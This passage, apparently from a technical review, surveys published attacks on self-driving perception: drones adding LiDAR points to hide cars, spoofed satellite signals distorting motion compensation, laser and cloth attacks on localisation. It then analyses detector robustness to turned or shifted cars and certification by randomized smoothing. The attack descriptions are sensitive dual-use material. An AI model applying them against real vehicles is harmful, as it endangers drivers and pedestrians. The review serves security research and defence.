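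They first attacked PIXOR, a detector that works on a bird's-eye view, in 200 KITTI scenes with one target car each. They searched a 4 m by 4 m by 1 m space above the car and represented each object by four random points within 20 cm. The attack hid the car in 93 per cent of scenes when the search tried 50 locations at a time, and in 77 per cent when it tried 20. More than half of the successful attacks needed at most two objects. In tests on other detectors over 100 scenes, the attack succeeded 71 per cent of the time against VoxelNet (SECOND's predecessor), 74 per cent against PointPillars and 89 per cent against F-PointNet, which starts from a camera's detections. Attacks on VoxelNet and PointPillars needed five or six objects on average.

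In the physical test, two commercial drones hovered above a car while a vehicle with a 64-beam LiDAR approached from 30 m to 5 m. Each drone added only three to five points to a sweep. The detector, PIXOR, missed the car in 88.5 per cent of 801 sweeps. The attack worked almost every time beyond 20 m and about four times in five between 5 and 10 m, where the car returned more points. The vehicle approached at only about 2 m/s, and the detector used no camera.

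The attacker here chooses a shift for each added object and does not move the car, so the result does not measure how SECOND or any other detector responds to a turned car. It does show that confidence can depend heavily on the positions of a few points, especially near the edges of a car, where Zhu and colleagues found most of the damaging locations. These locations form regions. Displacing the objects by 15 cm lowered the success rate only from 82 to 78 per cent, and the rate changed little for displacements up to 40 cm. If harmful car poses span similarly wide ranges, an attacker would not need to position a car precisely.

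Preparation is the main practical obstacle to the attack. Zhu and colleagues first scanned the scene from several directions and distances, and they acknowledge that locations found for one street may not work on another. Retraining PIXOR with random clusters of points near the cars helped only modestly, and the attack still succeeded 75 per cent of the time.

Lou and colleagues used the same idea to disturb a car's box instead of removing it. They placed cardboard around a parked car so that errors in its detected position, size and heading made the victim's software predict that the parked car would drive off. In one trial on their test car, the predicted path crossed the victim's planned path, and the victim braked suddenly. The same placement posed no threat when the victim approached faster, so they developed a way to search for placements that work at various speeds. Their attack reached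 a collision rate of up to 63 per cent on nuScenes data and also worked on the test car. They assumed full knowledge of the victim's detection, tracking and prediction models, which is a much stronger assumption than being able to query a detector.

### Errors in the vehicle's own movement

An attacker could also leave every object in place and disturb the vehicle's estimate of its own position. Li, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling LiDAR Perception via Adversarial Trajectory Perturbation*, explain how such an error reaches the detector. At 30 m/s, with a scanner that turns 20 times a second, the LiDAR moves 1.5 m during one sweep. Motion compensation corrects for this by moving each packet, a small group of points recorded together, to where it would have been at one reference moment. In simplified notation, the corrected cloud is

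P = [T₀P₀; T₁P₁; …; T_{N−1}P_{N−1}],

where P_n is packet n and T_n the rotation and shift between the vehicle's pose at that moment and at the reference moment. The cloud is therefore a function of the estimated trajectory. If the estimate of T_n is wrong, packet n ends up in the wrong place, even though the LiDAR measured every distance correctly.

Vehicles commonly estimate their trajectory by combining satellite positioning, inertial sensors and LiDAR or camera localisation. An attacker could therefore distort the point cloud by sending false satellite signals, without access to the LiDAR or the software. Because the function that maps the trajectory to the point cloud is differentiable, an attacker with a copy of the detector can use its gradients to find the small trajectory errors that do the most damage.

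Li and colleagues tested this on nuScenes with PointRCNN. They divided each sweep into 100 packets and allowed errors of up to 10 cm in position and 0.01 in the entries of the rotation matrix. For a rotation about one axis, 0.01 is about 0.6 degrees. They compared the chosen errors with random noise that had a standard deviation of the same size. The published results Li and colleagues give for easy cars, at an IoU of 0.7 over 1,000 validation samples, start from an AP of 47.4 per cent without any attack:

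| Error in the trajectory | AP with random errors | AP with chosen errors |
|---|---|---|
| Position | 17.0 | 11.7 |
| Orientation | 12.3 | 2.4 |
| Both | 5.7 | 0.2 |

For moderate cars, AP fell from 21.6 to 5.9 with chosen position errors and to almost zero with both kinds of error. A position error that followed a smooth cubic curve over the sweep was nearly as harmful as one that jumped between packets. The smooth error lowered AP for easy cars to 12.5.

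The same errors also harmed a detector that was not used to choose them. Li and colleagues applied them to PointPillar++, a version of PointPillars that also records which parts of the scene are visible to the LiDAR. Its mean AP over ten categories fell from 35.4 to 14.8 per cent when both position and orientation were wrong. AP for cars fell from 80.0 to 45.0, and for pedestrians from 66.9 to 18.6. They gave no random-noise results for this detector, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from choosing the errors carefully rather than at random.

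The random errors in the table caused much of the harm, particularly for position. This suggests that poor motion compensation could be dangerous even without an attacker. But the random noise was independent from one packet to the next, whereas a real position estimate usually drifts smoothly. A test with random but smooth errors would be better evidence about ordinary driving.

Each packet has its own error, so these errors do not move the whole cloud rigidly. A packet covers 3.6 degrees. A car 1.8 m wide spans about 10 degrees at 10 m, so errors can move three or four slices of it separately. At 50 m it spans 2 degrees and usually falls within one or two packets, so it mostly moves as a whole. Orientation errors also move distant points further. An error of 0.6 degrees moves a point 40 m away by about 0.4 m. If this displacement is sideways, even a perfectly equivariant detector would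 fail the test at an IoU of 0.7, because its box would move with the points.

Part of the measured drop may also have a cause other than the errors the attack chose. When one version of the attack targeted PointRCNN's final correction of the boxes, AP for easy cars stayed between 26.0 and 26.3 in 18 settings, whether the attack changed position, orientation or both. Such constant results suggest that the chosen errors had little effect in those runs, and that a step common to all of them, perhaps the simulated distortion, had already lowered AP to about 26. If so, the drop due to position errors would be from about 26 to 11.7, which is still serious but smaller than the full drop from 47.4.

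Li and colleagues simulated the spoofing and sent no false signals to a vehicle. They also had to assume that a sweep lasts 0.5 seconds instead of the real 0.05, because annotations were available only twice a second. An error that grows by 10 cm over 0.5 seconds looks like a speed error of 0.2 m/s, but over 0.05 seconds it looks like 2 m/s, which wheel and inertial sensors should detect much more easily. A constant position error, however large, has no effect in this equation, because T_n depends only on the difference between two positions and the error cancels.

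### Attacks on LiDAR localisation

In more recent work, researchers attack localisation through the LiDAR itself. A vehicle can find its position by scan matching, which searches for the rotation and shift that best align the current point cloud with a map or an earlier cloud. False or missing points can make this alignment inaccurate.

In *SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2025) did this with a roadside laser device. A single device can affect only one sector, so they looked for places where the points that fix the vehicle's position lie mostly in one direction. In tests on real ground vehicles, three popular localisation methods gave position errors of at least 4.2 m, more than a typical lane width. A vehicle touches the lane line after drifting 0.29 m on a local road or 0.74 m on a highway. The attacked systems used LiDAR alone, with no satellite or inertial sensors.

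Buildings and other distinctive surroundings made such attacks difficult. In *D-SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) therefore created a false wall that moved back and forth. In a real-world test in surroundings with many features, the false wall disrupted FAST-LIO2, which combines LiDAR with inertial measurements, while older laser attacks had no effect.

An attacker can also hide parts of the roadside without a laser. In *DisorientLiDAR*, Lao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) identified surfaces that help a localisation system align its scans and covered them with cloth that absorbs infrared light. On a real platform, hiding one region raised the error of GeoTransformer, a neural network that aligns point clouds, from 0.13 to 5.95 m for one pair of scans. They chose that pair because it was vulnerable, and they assumed that satellite positioning was unavailable. They also simulated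 the attack on Autoware, an open-source driving system, which used satellite and inertial data for its starting estimate. The errors were smaller, at 0.28 m and 1.8 degrees at one position and 0.5 m and 2.9 degrees at the next, and the trajectory gradually returned to normal after the vehicle left the area.

All three studies measured localisation, not object detection. A detector such as SECOND places its boxes relative to the scanner, so an error in the vehicle's map position does not change the measured distance to the car ahead. The error matters when software transfers the boxes to a map, where an orientation error of 2.9 degrees puts a car 50 m away about 2.5 m to the side, possibly in another lane. A localisation error could also displace the points that the detector receives, but only if the error changes during a sweep and motion compensation uses the faulty estimate.

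### Other sensors, motives and natural causes

One objection to these localisation attacks is that other sensors limit the position error. Li and colleagues accept that a vehicle could detect and filter out metre-level errors, but reply that their attack needs only small ones. This does not resolve a second objection, that the small error must appear within a fraction of a second. Inertial sensors are good at measuring movement over such short intervals, although they are not completely independent of satellite signals, because some systems use satellite positions to correct gyroscope drift.

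Other sensors make large, lasting errors hard to produce, provided that the system checks them against each other. Researchers have not taken this protection for granted, and *Drift with Devil* (Shen, Won and colleagues, 2020) studied how secure combined position estimates are under GPS spoofing. FAST-LIO2 failed under the moving false wall even though it included inertial data. But Nagata and colleagues detected spoofing with more than 90 per cent accuracy by comparing the LiDAR estimate with a separate inertial one, and then switched to the inertial estimate.

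Another objection is that an attacker with a car has no need to search for an angle at which the detector fails, because braking hard or swerving is enough to cause a crash. Lou and colleagues list other motives, including damaging a rival company's reputation and causing traffic jams. An attacker with these aims might prefer a method that looks like an accident. A badly parked car attracts less suspicion than a deliberate collision, and drones can leave within seconds. But these methods still require knowledge of the detector and preparation at the site, so the objection is persuasive for most would-be attackers.

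Natural causes are probably a greater threat than deliberate attacks. Li and colleagues cite upper-atmosphere disturbances that can cause satellite positioning errors of 2 to 10 m or more, and a solar radio burst that could cause horizontal errors of 50 m. These errors are much larger than 10 cm, but one that grows slowly would barely affect motion compensation. An error that grew steadily to 10 m over a minute would change by less than 1 cm during a 0.05-second sweep.

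Ordinary movement is a more common hazard. Hard braking tips a vehicle and its scanner forward, a movement that SECOND's training did not include, and any busy junction contains cars at many angles. If each of 1,000 vehicles passed 100 turning cars a day, a failure that occurs in one encounter out of 10,000 would happen ten times a day across the fleet. Worst-case tests can find such failures, but estimating how often they happen also requires data on how often cars are in the poses that cause them.

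## How badly do the detectors fail when the car ahead is turned or moved?

In a driving simulator, Huang and colleagues turned the car ahead by up to 30 degrees, or placed it between 10 and 15 m away, and recorded the worst result for each of five detectors. With turns of up to 10 degrees, CLOCs and two other fusion detectors kept a high confidence and a roughly correct box in at least 90 per cent of the scenarios. With turns of up to 30 degrees, no detector kept both in more than 2 of the 62 scenarios.

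### The simulated test

The simulator was CARLA, an open-source program for self-driving research. *KITTI-CARLA* (Deschaud, 2021) had already reproduced KITTI's sensors there, including colour cameras with a 72-degree field of view. Huang and colleagues generated 5,000 frames of this kind in one simulated town with 100 vehicles and 50 pedestrians. They trained the detectors on 3,500 and tested them on the other 1,500.

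All five detectors scored 100 per cent AP on the simulated test frames. On real KITTI data, SECOND scores 78.43 per cent for cars of moderate difficulty, and MonoCon, which uses only a camera, scores 19.03 per cent. The simulated town is evidently much easier than a real street, and an ordinary accuracy test there does not distinguish between the detectors.

For the attacks, Huang and colleagues placed the ego vehicle at 15 random points in the same town and put another car in front of it. They varied the car's colour and added or removed buildings and pedestrians, which gave 62 scenarios for rotation and 62 for shifts. The sample is small, and so is the town, which has 2.9 km of drivable road according to *Mapless Online Detection of Dynamic Objects in 3D Lidar* (2018). Four of the 15 points supply 40 of the 62 scenarios. Colour does not change the coordinates that SECOND receives, and ignoring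 it leaves only 38 distinct arrangements. A difference of a few scenarios between two detectors therefore means little.

In each scenario, the search covered yaw angles from −30 to 30 degrees in steps of 0.01 degrees, or distances from 10 to 15 m in steps of 1 mm. Each rotation step moves the corner of a car by about 0.4 mm. The simulator produced a new scan and a new image for each setting, rather than editing existing point clouds. The search took 11,000 runs per scenario pair, or 682,000 for each detector. Huang and colleagues call it equivalent to PGD, a standard attack that follows a network's gradients towards a worse result. An exhaustive search is more dependable, because a gradient attack can get stuck before it reaches the worst point.

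They kept the lowest confidence and the lowest IoU found in each scenario and reported two measures:

- Det@80 is the share of scenarios in which the confidence stays above 0.8 over the whole range.
- AP@50 is the share in which the IoU stays above 0.5 over the whole range. Despite its name, it is not the usual average precision.

Before the car ahead is turned or moved, all five detectors score 100 per cent on both AP@50 and Det@80. Each scenario counts for 1.61 percentage points. A box can pass AP@50 even if its confidence is too low for Det@80, and the lowest confidence and the lowest IoU can occur at different angles. Neither measure counts false alarms, because Huang and colleagues looked only at the car ahead.

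### Turning the car

The table gives the results for the ordinary, unsmoothed detectors. Each range includes the smaller ones, so the figures in a row can only stay the same or fall as the range widens.

| Detector | Measure | Within 10° | 15° | 20° | 25° | 30° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SECOND | Det@80 | 19.35% | 19.35% | 19.35% | 1.61% | 1.61% |
| | AP@50 | 96.77% | 96.77% | 96.77% | 83.87% | 51.61% |
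| CLOCs | Det@80 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 20.97% | 3.23% |
| | AP@50 | 90.32% | 90.32% | 88.71% | 87.10% | 80.65% |
| FocalsConv | Det@80 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98.39% |
| | AP@50 | 96.77% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| MVX-Net | Det@80 | 100% | 100% | 90.32% | 3.23% | 3.23% |
| | AP@50 | 96.77% | 96.77% | 96.77% | 75.81% | 75.81% |
| MonoCon | Det@80 | 58.06% | 58.06% | 58.06% | 45.16% | 32.26% |
| | AP@50 | 56.45% | 54.84% | 53.23% | 35.48% | 0% |

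The detectors fail in different ways. CLOCs is confident in every scenario when the car ahead is rotated by up to 20 degrees, but in only 3.23 per cent of scenarios when the range widens to 30 degrees, although most of its boxes remain acceptable. FocalsConv is confident at almost every angle, but its boxes fail in all 62 scenarios once the range reaches 15 degrees. This may be the more dangerous failure, because a vehicle would act on a confident box in the wrong place. SECOND usually produces an acceptable box, but its confidence is below 0.8, and about half of its boxes also fail within the 30-degree range.

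SECOND, CLOCs and MVX-Net all lose much of their confidence between 20 and 25 degrees of rotation, possibly because of how SECOND matches cars to anchors in training. In the published version, a car turned more than about 25 degrees from an anchor no longer matches it, so training includes few positive examples at larger angles. CLOCs depends heavily on SECOND's scores, and MVX-Net is built on VoxelNet, SECOND's predecessor. No one has tested this explanation on the simulated scenarios, and it would not apply to versions of SECOND that round the car's yaw before matching.

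### What the confidence threshold changes

SECOND's score of 19.35 per cent within 20 degrees looks like a near-total failure to detect the car. Most of it comes from the threshold of 0.8. In their appendix, Huang and colleagues repeat the analysis with thresholds of 0.2 and 0.5:

| Detector | Within 20°: 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | Within 30°: 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SECOND | 100% | 100% | 0% | 67.74% | 3.23% | 0% |
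| CLOCs | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 74.19% | 3.23% |
| FocalsConv | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98.39% |
| MVX-Net | 100% | 100% | 90.32% | 100% | 100% | 3.23% |
| MonoCon | 70.97% | 70.97% | 58.06% | 70.97% | 70.97% | 32.26% |

When the car ahead is rotated by up to 20 degrees, SECOND's confidence never drops below 0.5 in any scenario, so a vehicle with a detection threshold of 0.5 would detect the car at every angle in that range. But its confidence stays at or above 0.5 in only 8 of 62 scenarios for rotations up to 25 degrees, and in only 2 for rotations up to 30 degrees. In 20 scenarios, it drops below 0.2 at some angle.

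At a confidence threshold of 0.5, MVX-Net no longer collapses at 25 degrees, and CLOCs recovers most of its detections. MonoCon, however, has the same score at 0.2 and 0.5, so lowering the threshold would not recover the cars it misses. Its confidence drops below 0.2 at some angle in 18 scenarios and never drops below 0.5 in the other 44.

Using 0.8 for every detector is fair only if a score of 0.8 means the same thing for each. *Query2Uncertainty* (Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) reports that modern 3D detectors remain poorly calibrated, meaning that their confidence does not match the share of their boxes that are correct. The work used a camera detector and a LiDAR detector that uses SECOND's encoder. It also reports that the usual corrections, which rescale the scores after training, fail to adapt when conditions change, for example in heavy rain or snow. A rescaling fitted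 to SECOND's scores on cars that drive straight ahead might therefore do little for cars that have turned.

CLOCs computes its scores with a separate network, which may give higher scores than SECOND for equally reliable boxes. A better comparison would set each detector's threshold so that all produce the same number of false alarms. Lowering SECOND's threshold to 0.5 adds false alarms, but Huang and colleagues do not measure how many.

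The paper's tables also disagree in places. For SECOND under rotations within 10 degrees, the main table gives a Det@80 of 19.35 per cent and the appendix gives 0, although both describe the unsmoothed detector. For MonoCon within 25 degrees, AP@50 is 35.48 per cent in one table and 16.13 per cent in the other. The broad pattern holds, since SECOND does badly at the 0.8 threshold in both tables, but the discrepancies are another reason not to rely on small gaps between results.

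### How far off are the boxes?

A useful comparison is a detector that finds the car but ignores its turn. Suppose it returns a box of the right size, 4.5 m by 1.8 m, with the right centre, and leaves the yaw at zero. If A is the ground area of the box and I the area that it shares with the true box, the heights cancel and

IoU = I / (2A − I).

A is 8.1 m². The shared area is an octagon, because each box cuts the four corners off the other.

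| Turn of the car | Shared area | IoU if the box ignores the turn |
|---|---|---|
| 10° | 7.18 m² | 0.80 |
| 15° | 6.78 m² | 0.72 |
| 20° | 6.42 m² | 0.66 |
| 25° | 6.06 m² | 0.60 |
| 30° | 5.72 m² | 0.55 |

This box would pass AP@50 at every angle in the test, so a detector that fails must make some other error as well, or turn its box the wrong way.

Turning the car by at most 15 degrees lowers FocalsConv's IoU from 0.72 to below 0.5 in all 62 scenarios. If its boxes ignore the turn, they need only also be about 0.3 m too high or too low to cause this drop for a car 1.5 m tall. If they follow the turn perfectly, they must be about 0.6 m off to the side, 1.5 m off lengthwise, or the wrong size. FocalsConv still finds the car in 60 scenarios, where its IoU stays above 0.3 even for turns of up to 30 degrees.

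The change is also oddly sudden. FocalsConv passes in 60 scenarios within 10 degrees and in none within 15. If surroundings such as buildings or pedestrians caused the failures, the failures would probably begin at different angles in different scenarios. A shared cause is more likely, such as a consistent offset in the boxes or a fault in how the test processes them.

SECOND's results are roughly what one would expect from a detector that only partly follows the car's turn. Within 10 degrees it never keeps an IoU above 0.8, and a box with zero yaw would also fall just short of that. At 30 degrees such a box would be only slightly above 0.5, and a vertical error of 8 cm would push it below. That would fit SECOND's fall to 51.61 per cent, but this is a guess without separate figures for yaw, position and size errors.

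### Moving the car further away

In the second experiment the car ahead faced forward, and only its distance changed.

| Detector | Measure | 10–11 m | 10–12 m | 10–13 m | 10–14 m | 10–15 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SECOND | Det@80 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| | AP@50 | 93.55% | 80.65% | 80.65% | 80.65% | 80.65% |
| CLOCs | Det@80 | 100% | 100% | 85.48% | 64.52% | 64.52% |
| | AP@50 | 93.55% | 80.65% | 80.65% | 80.65% | 80.65% |
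| FocalsConv | Det@80 | 96.77% | 96.77% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| | AP@50 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| MVX-Net | Det@80 | 88.71% | 88.71% | 88.71% | 88.71% | 20.97% |
| | AP@50 | 96.77% | 96.77% | 96.77% | 96.77% | 96.77% |
| MonoCon | Det@80 | 66.13% | 62.90% | 56.45% | 46.77% | 27.42% |
| | AP@50 | 77.42% | 74.19% | 72.58% | 33.87% | 1.61% |

Huang and colleagues chose the range of distances after trying out the detectors. They report that all five were accurate below 10 m and much worse by 15 m. The table only partly supports this, because the boxes of SECOND, CLOCs and MVX-Net stay accurate to the end of the range. An earlier version of the paper instead justified the range by a difference between the detectors at around 11 m. In either case, the range deliberately covers distances where detectors fail, so the percentages cannot be used to estimate how often detectors miss cars in traffic.

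The weakness at 15 m probably reflects the simulated set-up, since 15 m is a short distance and, on real KITTI data, CLOCs improves on SECOND most at 40 to 50 m. One likely cause is the small size of the images, which are 64 by 87 pixels, one sixteenth the height and width of the KITTI-CARLA images. If they cover the same 72-degree view, a car 1.8 m wide is about 11 pixels across at 10 m and 7 at 15 m. For a detector that estimates distance from apparent width, a one-pixel error in width would put the distance off by about 1 m at 10 m. At 14 m, the same error would put it off by about 2 m, which is too much for an IoU of 0.5.

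This fits the steep fall in MonoCon's AP@50 beyond 13 m. Huang and colleagues similarly suggest that SECOND outperforms MonoCon at longer distances because images lack depth information.

SECOND uses no camera, so small images cannot explain its Det@80 of zero. At a confidence threshold of 0.2, SECOND detects the car in every scenario over the whole range. At 0.5, it does so in 70.97 per cent of scenarios up to 12 m, but in only 12.90 per cent when the range extends to 13 m. Its confidence is therefore less stable under these shifts than under turns of up to 20 degrees.

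FocalsConv fails more completely. Its AP@50 is zero within the first metre of movement. Ignoring the movement would not produce this result, because a box left at 10 m would still have an IoU of 0.64 (3.5 / 5.5) with a car at 11 m. Beyond 12 m, FocalsConv begins to miss the car altogether. Even with a threshold of 0.2, its detection rate is 100 per cent over the range 10 to 12 m but only 14.52 per cent over 10 to 14 m.

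### Which detector holds up best?

Huang and colleagues rank the detectors under rotation in the order FocalsConv, MVX-Net, MonoCon, CLOCs, SECOND. This order broadly fits the results for their smoothed detectors, which take the median output over many noisy copies of the input, but it does not fit the unsmoothed detectors at any range of rotation. CLOCs performs far better than MonoCon for rotations up to 20 degrees, while MonoCon performs far better than both CLOCs and MVX-Net when the range extends to 25 or 30 degrees.

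They also conclude that fusion detectors find the car more reliably than single-sensor detectors. At a threshold of 0.8 and turns of up to 30 degrees, this is true of FocalsConv but not of CLOCs or MVX-Net. Those two each pass in 2 scenarios, while MonoCon, a single-sensor detector, passes in 20. At a threshold of 0.5, all three fusion detectors pass in more scenarios than the single-sensor detectors, though CLOCs passes in only two more than MonoCon.

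The paper ranks CLOCs first for box accuracy under rotation. At an IoU threshold of 0.5, the unsmoothed CLOCs leads only when the rotation range exceeds 20 degrees. The evidence is stronger at a threshold of 0.8, where CLOCs passes in 90.32 per cent of scenarios within 15 degrees and every other detector passes in none.

For shifts, the main paper ranks CLOCs first on both confidence and box quality, followed by SECOND, MonoCon and MVX-Net at about the same level, with FocalsConv last. But MVX-Net has the best boxes in all five ranges. SECOND and MonoCon also differ on both measures, as MonoCon is more confident and SECOND's boxes are far better over the full range.

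A vehicle needs a box that is both confident and well placed. Huang and colleagues do not report how many scenarios pass both tests, but the number cannot exceed the smaller of the two scores. Converted into scenarios, the upper limits are:

| Range | SECOND | CLOCs | FocalsConv | MVX-Net | MonoCon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn within 10° | 12 | 56 | 60 | 60 | 35 |
| Turn within 20° | 12 | 55 | 0 | 56 | 33 |
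| Turn within 30° | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Distance 10–12 m | 0 | 50 | 0 | 55 | 39 |
| Distance 10–14 m | 0 | 40 | 0 | 55 | 21 |
| Distance 10–15 m | 0 | 40 | 0 | 13 | 1 |

CLOCs and MVX-Net are the most robust by this count, but neither is better at every distance. From 10 to 14 m, MVX-Net passes both tests in at least 53 scenarios and CLOCs in at most 40. At 15 m, CLOCs does better because MVX-Net's confidence drops below 0.8. Using a camera does not guarantee robustness, since FocalsConv uses one and does no better than the camera-only MonoCon in five of the six rows.

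### Why CLOCs does well and FocalsConv badly

Huang and colleagues offer untested explanations for both results. They suggest that CLOCs beats SECOND because its image detector proposes candidates that the LiDAR detector misses. This cannot be right if they mean additional 3D boxes, because CLOCs, as Pang and colleagues designed it, only rescores the boxes that SECOND proposes. An extra candidate in the image can still help by raising the score of one of those boxes.

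The measurements agree with this narrower account. For rotations within 20 degrees, CLOCs raises Det@80 from 19.35 to 100 per cent, but its AP@50 is slightly lower than SECOND's. For shifts beyond 11 m, the two detectors have identical AP@50 scores in the main table, as one might expect, since both choose from the same boxes.

The results at an IoU of 0.8 suggest that the camera also helps CLOCs pick the more accurate box. For rotations within 15 degrees, CLOCs keeps an IoU above 0.8 in 56 scenarios, which a box that ignored the turn could not do. If both tests used the same trained SECOND network, SECOND must have proposed those accurate boxes but scored worse ones higher. The camera would then have helped because the rectangle around a correctly turned box fits the car's outline in the image more closely. Running SECOND alone and listing all its candidate boxes would show whether this explanation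 is right.

Huang and colleagues suggest that FocalsConv fails under shifts because it relies heavily on image features and a shift affects both the image and the point cloud. This is plausible given the design, in which Chen and colleagues add image features to the LiDAR features both when the network selects the important voxels and in the output of those voxels. The image features come from a few layers at a quarter of the image's resolution, so in an image of 64 by 87 pixels, a car at 15 m would be less than two cells wide.

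Reliance on the camera may contribute to FocalsConv's failure, but it cannot be the whole explanation. A turn affects both sensors at once, and FocalsConv is still the most confident of the five detectors under rotation. MVX-Net also mixes image features into its LiDAR features, yet its boxes are the best under shifts. Chen and colleagues also describe a version of FocalsConv without a camera, and running it on the same 62 scenarios would directly test the camera's role.

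Individual failures suggest that the surroundings matter too. In the examples Huang and colleagues show, MonoCon misses a turned car near a puddle and trees of a similar colour, and SECOND misses cars close to benches or grass. They offer these surroundings as possible reasons for the misses, but do not report removing the benches and repeating the scan, which would be easy in a simulator.

### How long would a failure last?

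The worst result over 5,000 distances does not show whether a detector fails at one of them or at a thousand, which makes a large difference for a vehicle. If the car ahead pulls away at 1 m/s and the LiDAR turns ten times a second, the car moves 0.1 m, or 100 search steps, between sweeps. A failure confined to 1 mm would then have a one per cent chance of coinciding with any sweep, and would affect only that sweep. A failure spanning half a metre would hide the car for about five sweeps in a row, or half a second. The same holds for rotation, since a car turning at 10 degrees a second also covers 100 search steps between sweeps.

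Huang and colleagues do not report how wide the failing ranges are. With a threshold of 0.5, however, SECOND never fails within 20 degrees but fails in 60 of 62 scenarios within 30 degrees. If isolated accidents caused these failures, such as a row of points crossing a voxel border, some should occur at small angles too. The pattern looks more like a steady loss of confidence as the car turns, in which case the failing range could be several degrees wide.

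The rarer failures at small rotations could span a much narrower range of angles. SECOND, FocalsConv and MVX-Net each fail AP@50 in two scenarios within 10 degrees, but the results don't show whether those boxes fail at a single angle or over most of the range. The search already covers each range in fine steps, so counting the failing steps would answer this without new simulation.

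## Can a detector be proved safe over a whole range of rotations or shifts?

Limited proofs are possible. Huang and colleagues derived lower bounds on the confidence and IoU of modified detectors. Each bound holds for every angle up to 30 degrees, or every distance from 10 to 15 m, in one simulated scene. For CLOCs and rotations of up to 30 degrees, the bound on confidence is above 0.8 in half of the 62 scenarios, and the bound on IoU is above 0.5 in 53.23 per cent. The proofs hold with 95 per cent statistical confidence and assume that the sensor data change in a regular way between neighbouring angles.

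A certificate is a proven lower bound on a detector's performance at every angle in a range. A search cannot give this guarantee because it tests only some of those angles. Even if it tests angles 0.01 degrees apart, a row of points might cross a voxel border at an angle in between and change the detector's output.

### How noise can produce a guarantee

Some methods try to prove robustness by following every possible input through a network, layer by layer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) noted in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that none of these methods had worked on networks large enough for ImageNet, a huge collection of photographs. They improved randomized smoothing, a different method that works with any architecture because it uses only the network's outputs.

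Let f be a classifier. Randomized smoothing adds random noise to many copies of the input x, runs f on each copy and takes the most common answer. The result is a new, smoothed classifier:

g(x) = the class c with the highest probability P(f(x + ε) = c).

Each number in the noise ε comes from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Cohen and colleagues proved that g gives the same answer for every altered input x + δ with ‖δ‖ < R, where

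R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Here ‖δ‖ is the length of the change, the square root of the sum of the squares of its entries. Under noise, the most common class has probability p_A and the runner-up has probability p_B. Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable lies below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For example, if σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, no change shorter than 0.64 can alter the predicted class.

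Changing the input by δ moves every noisy copy by δ. If δ is small compared with σ, the old and new sets of copies overlap heavily, so f must give similar votes on both. The worst f has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ, and R is the distance at which this f would lose its lead.

Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a neural network, so in practice one runs f on many noisy copies and computes a cautious estimate. The guarantee therefore holds only with a chosen probability. On ImageNet, one smoothed classifier was right on 67 per cent of unaltered images, and Cohen and colleagues could guarantee a correct answer on 49 per cent of them for any change shorter than 0.5.

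### Certificates for single 3D shapes

A rotation changes nearly every coordinate at once, so the length of the total change soon exceeds R. If a shape has 1,024 points, each half a unit from the axis, a 10-degree rotation produces a change of length about 2.8, over four times the 0.64 in the example. Researchers therefore looked for certificates that apply to the rotation itself.

An early method, 3DCertify by Lorenz and colleagues (2021), calculates linear bounds on the network's output. According to *3DeformRS* (2022), the 3DCertify study used clouds of only 64 points and a single architecture, PointNet, while networks in practice may process at least 1,024 points.

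In *TPC*, Chu, Li and Li (2022) added the noise to the angle instead of the points. Their smoothed classifier turns the shape by many random angles and takes the most probable class. Turning a shape by α and then by β about the same axis is the same as turning it once by α + β, so the formula for R still applies, with σ and R now measured in degrees. The number of points no longer matters. Rotations about different axes do not add up this way, so they developed a more elaborate sampling procedure for these. They certified 69.2 per cent accuracy for any rotation within 10 degrees about any axis.

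Another comparison of TPC with 3DCertify used twisting, which turns each point by an angle proportional to its height and is therefore not rigid. For twists within 20 degrees, TPC's certified accuracy was 83.8 per cent and 3DCertify's was 20.3 per cent. However, 3DCertify's guarantee is certain, while TPC's holds with 99.9 per cent confidence. *3DeformRS* describes another smoothing method and tests it on 3-degree turns about one axis. Earlier certificates got weaker as the number of points grew, but those from 3DeformRS did not.

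Adding random noise to the rotation angle does not work for a car in a street. The proof requires that two turns in a row give the same result as one larger turn, and this fails when a new scan exposes a different side of the car. Huang and colleagues similarly point out that a turned car has no formula of the required kind. In practice, a vehicle would also have to know which points belong to the car ahead before it could turn them in its data, and finding that car is the purpose of the detector.

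### Medians for boxes

A detector also returns numbers, such as the position of a box, which cannot be decided by majority vote. Averaging them over the noisy copies works poorly. If the detector places a car at 20 m in 60 per cent of the copies and at 60 m in the other 40 per cent, the average is 36 m, where there is no car, while the median is 20 m, which matches the result for most copies.

Chiang, Curry and colleagues (2020), in *Detection as Regression*, therefore used medians and other percentiles. Write h_q(x) for the value that a fraction q of the noisy outputs fall below, so that h_0.5 is the median. They proved that for any change shorter than d,

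h_a(x) ≤ h_q(x + δ) ≤ h_b(x), with a = Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) − d/σ) and b = Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) + d/σ).

The median after the change must therefore lie between a lower and a higher percentile of the noisy outputs before the change. In the main experiment, d was 0.36 and σ was 0.25, which gives the 7.5th and 92.5th percentiles. The bound gets looser as the noisy outputs spread out.

Chiang and colleagues tested this on everyday photographs with the image detector YOLOv3, using 2,000 noisy copies of each photograph. The detector's AP was 48.66 per cent without smoothing and 31.93 per cent with it. The certified AP, which is the guaranteed minimum for any change within the limit, was only 4.21 per cent. Much of the difficulty was in matching boxes between copies, because a detector may list different objects in a different order for each one. An actual attack lowered the smoothed detector's recall by just 1.1 per cent,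 which suggests that the detector was far more robust than the proof could establish.

### How COMMIT covers a whole range

COMMIT, Huang and colleagues' method, extends median smoothing to two sensors and to movements of a car. It certifies only the car ahead. For the confidence certificate, it uses the highest-scoring box for that car, which avoids most of the matching problem.

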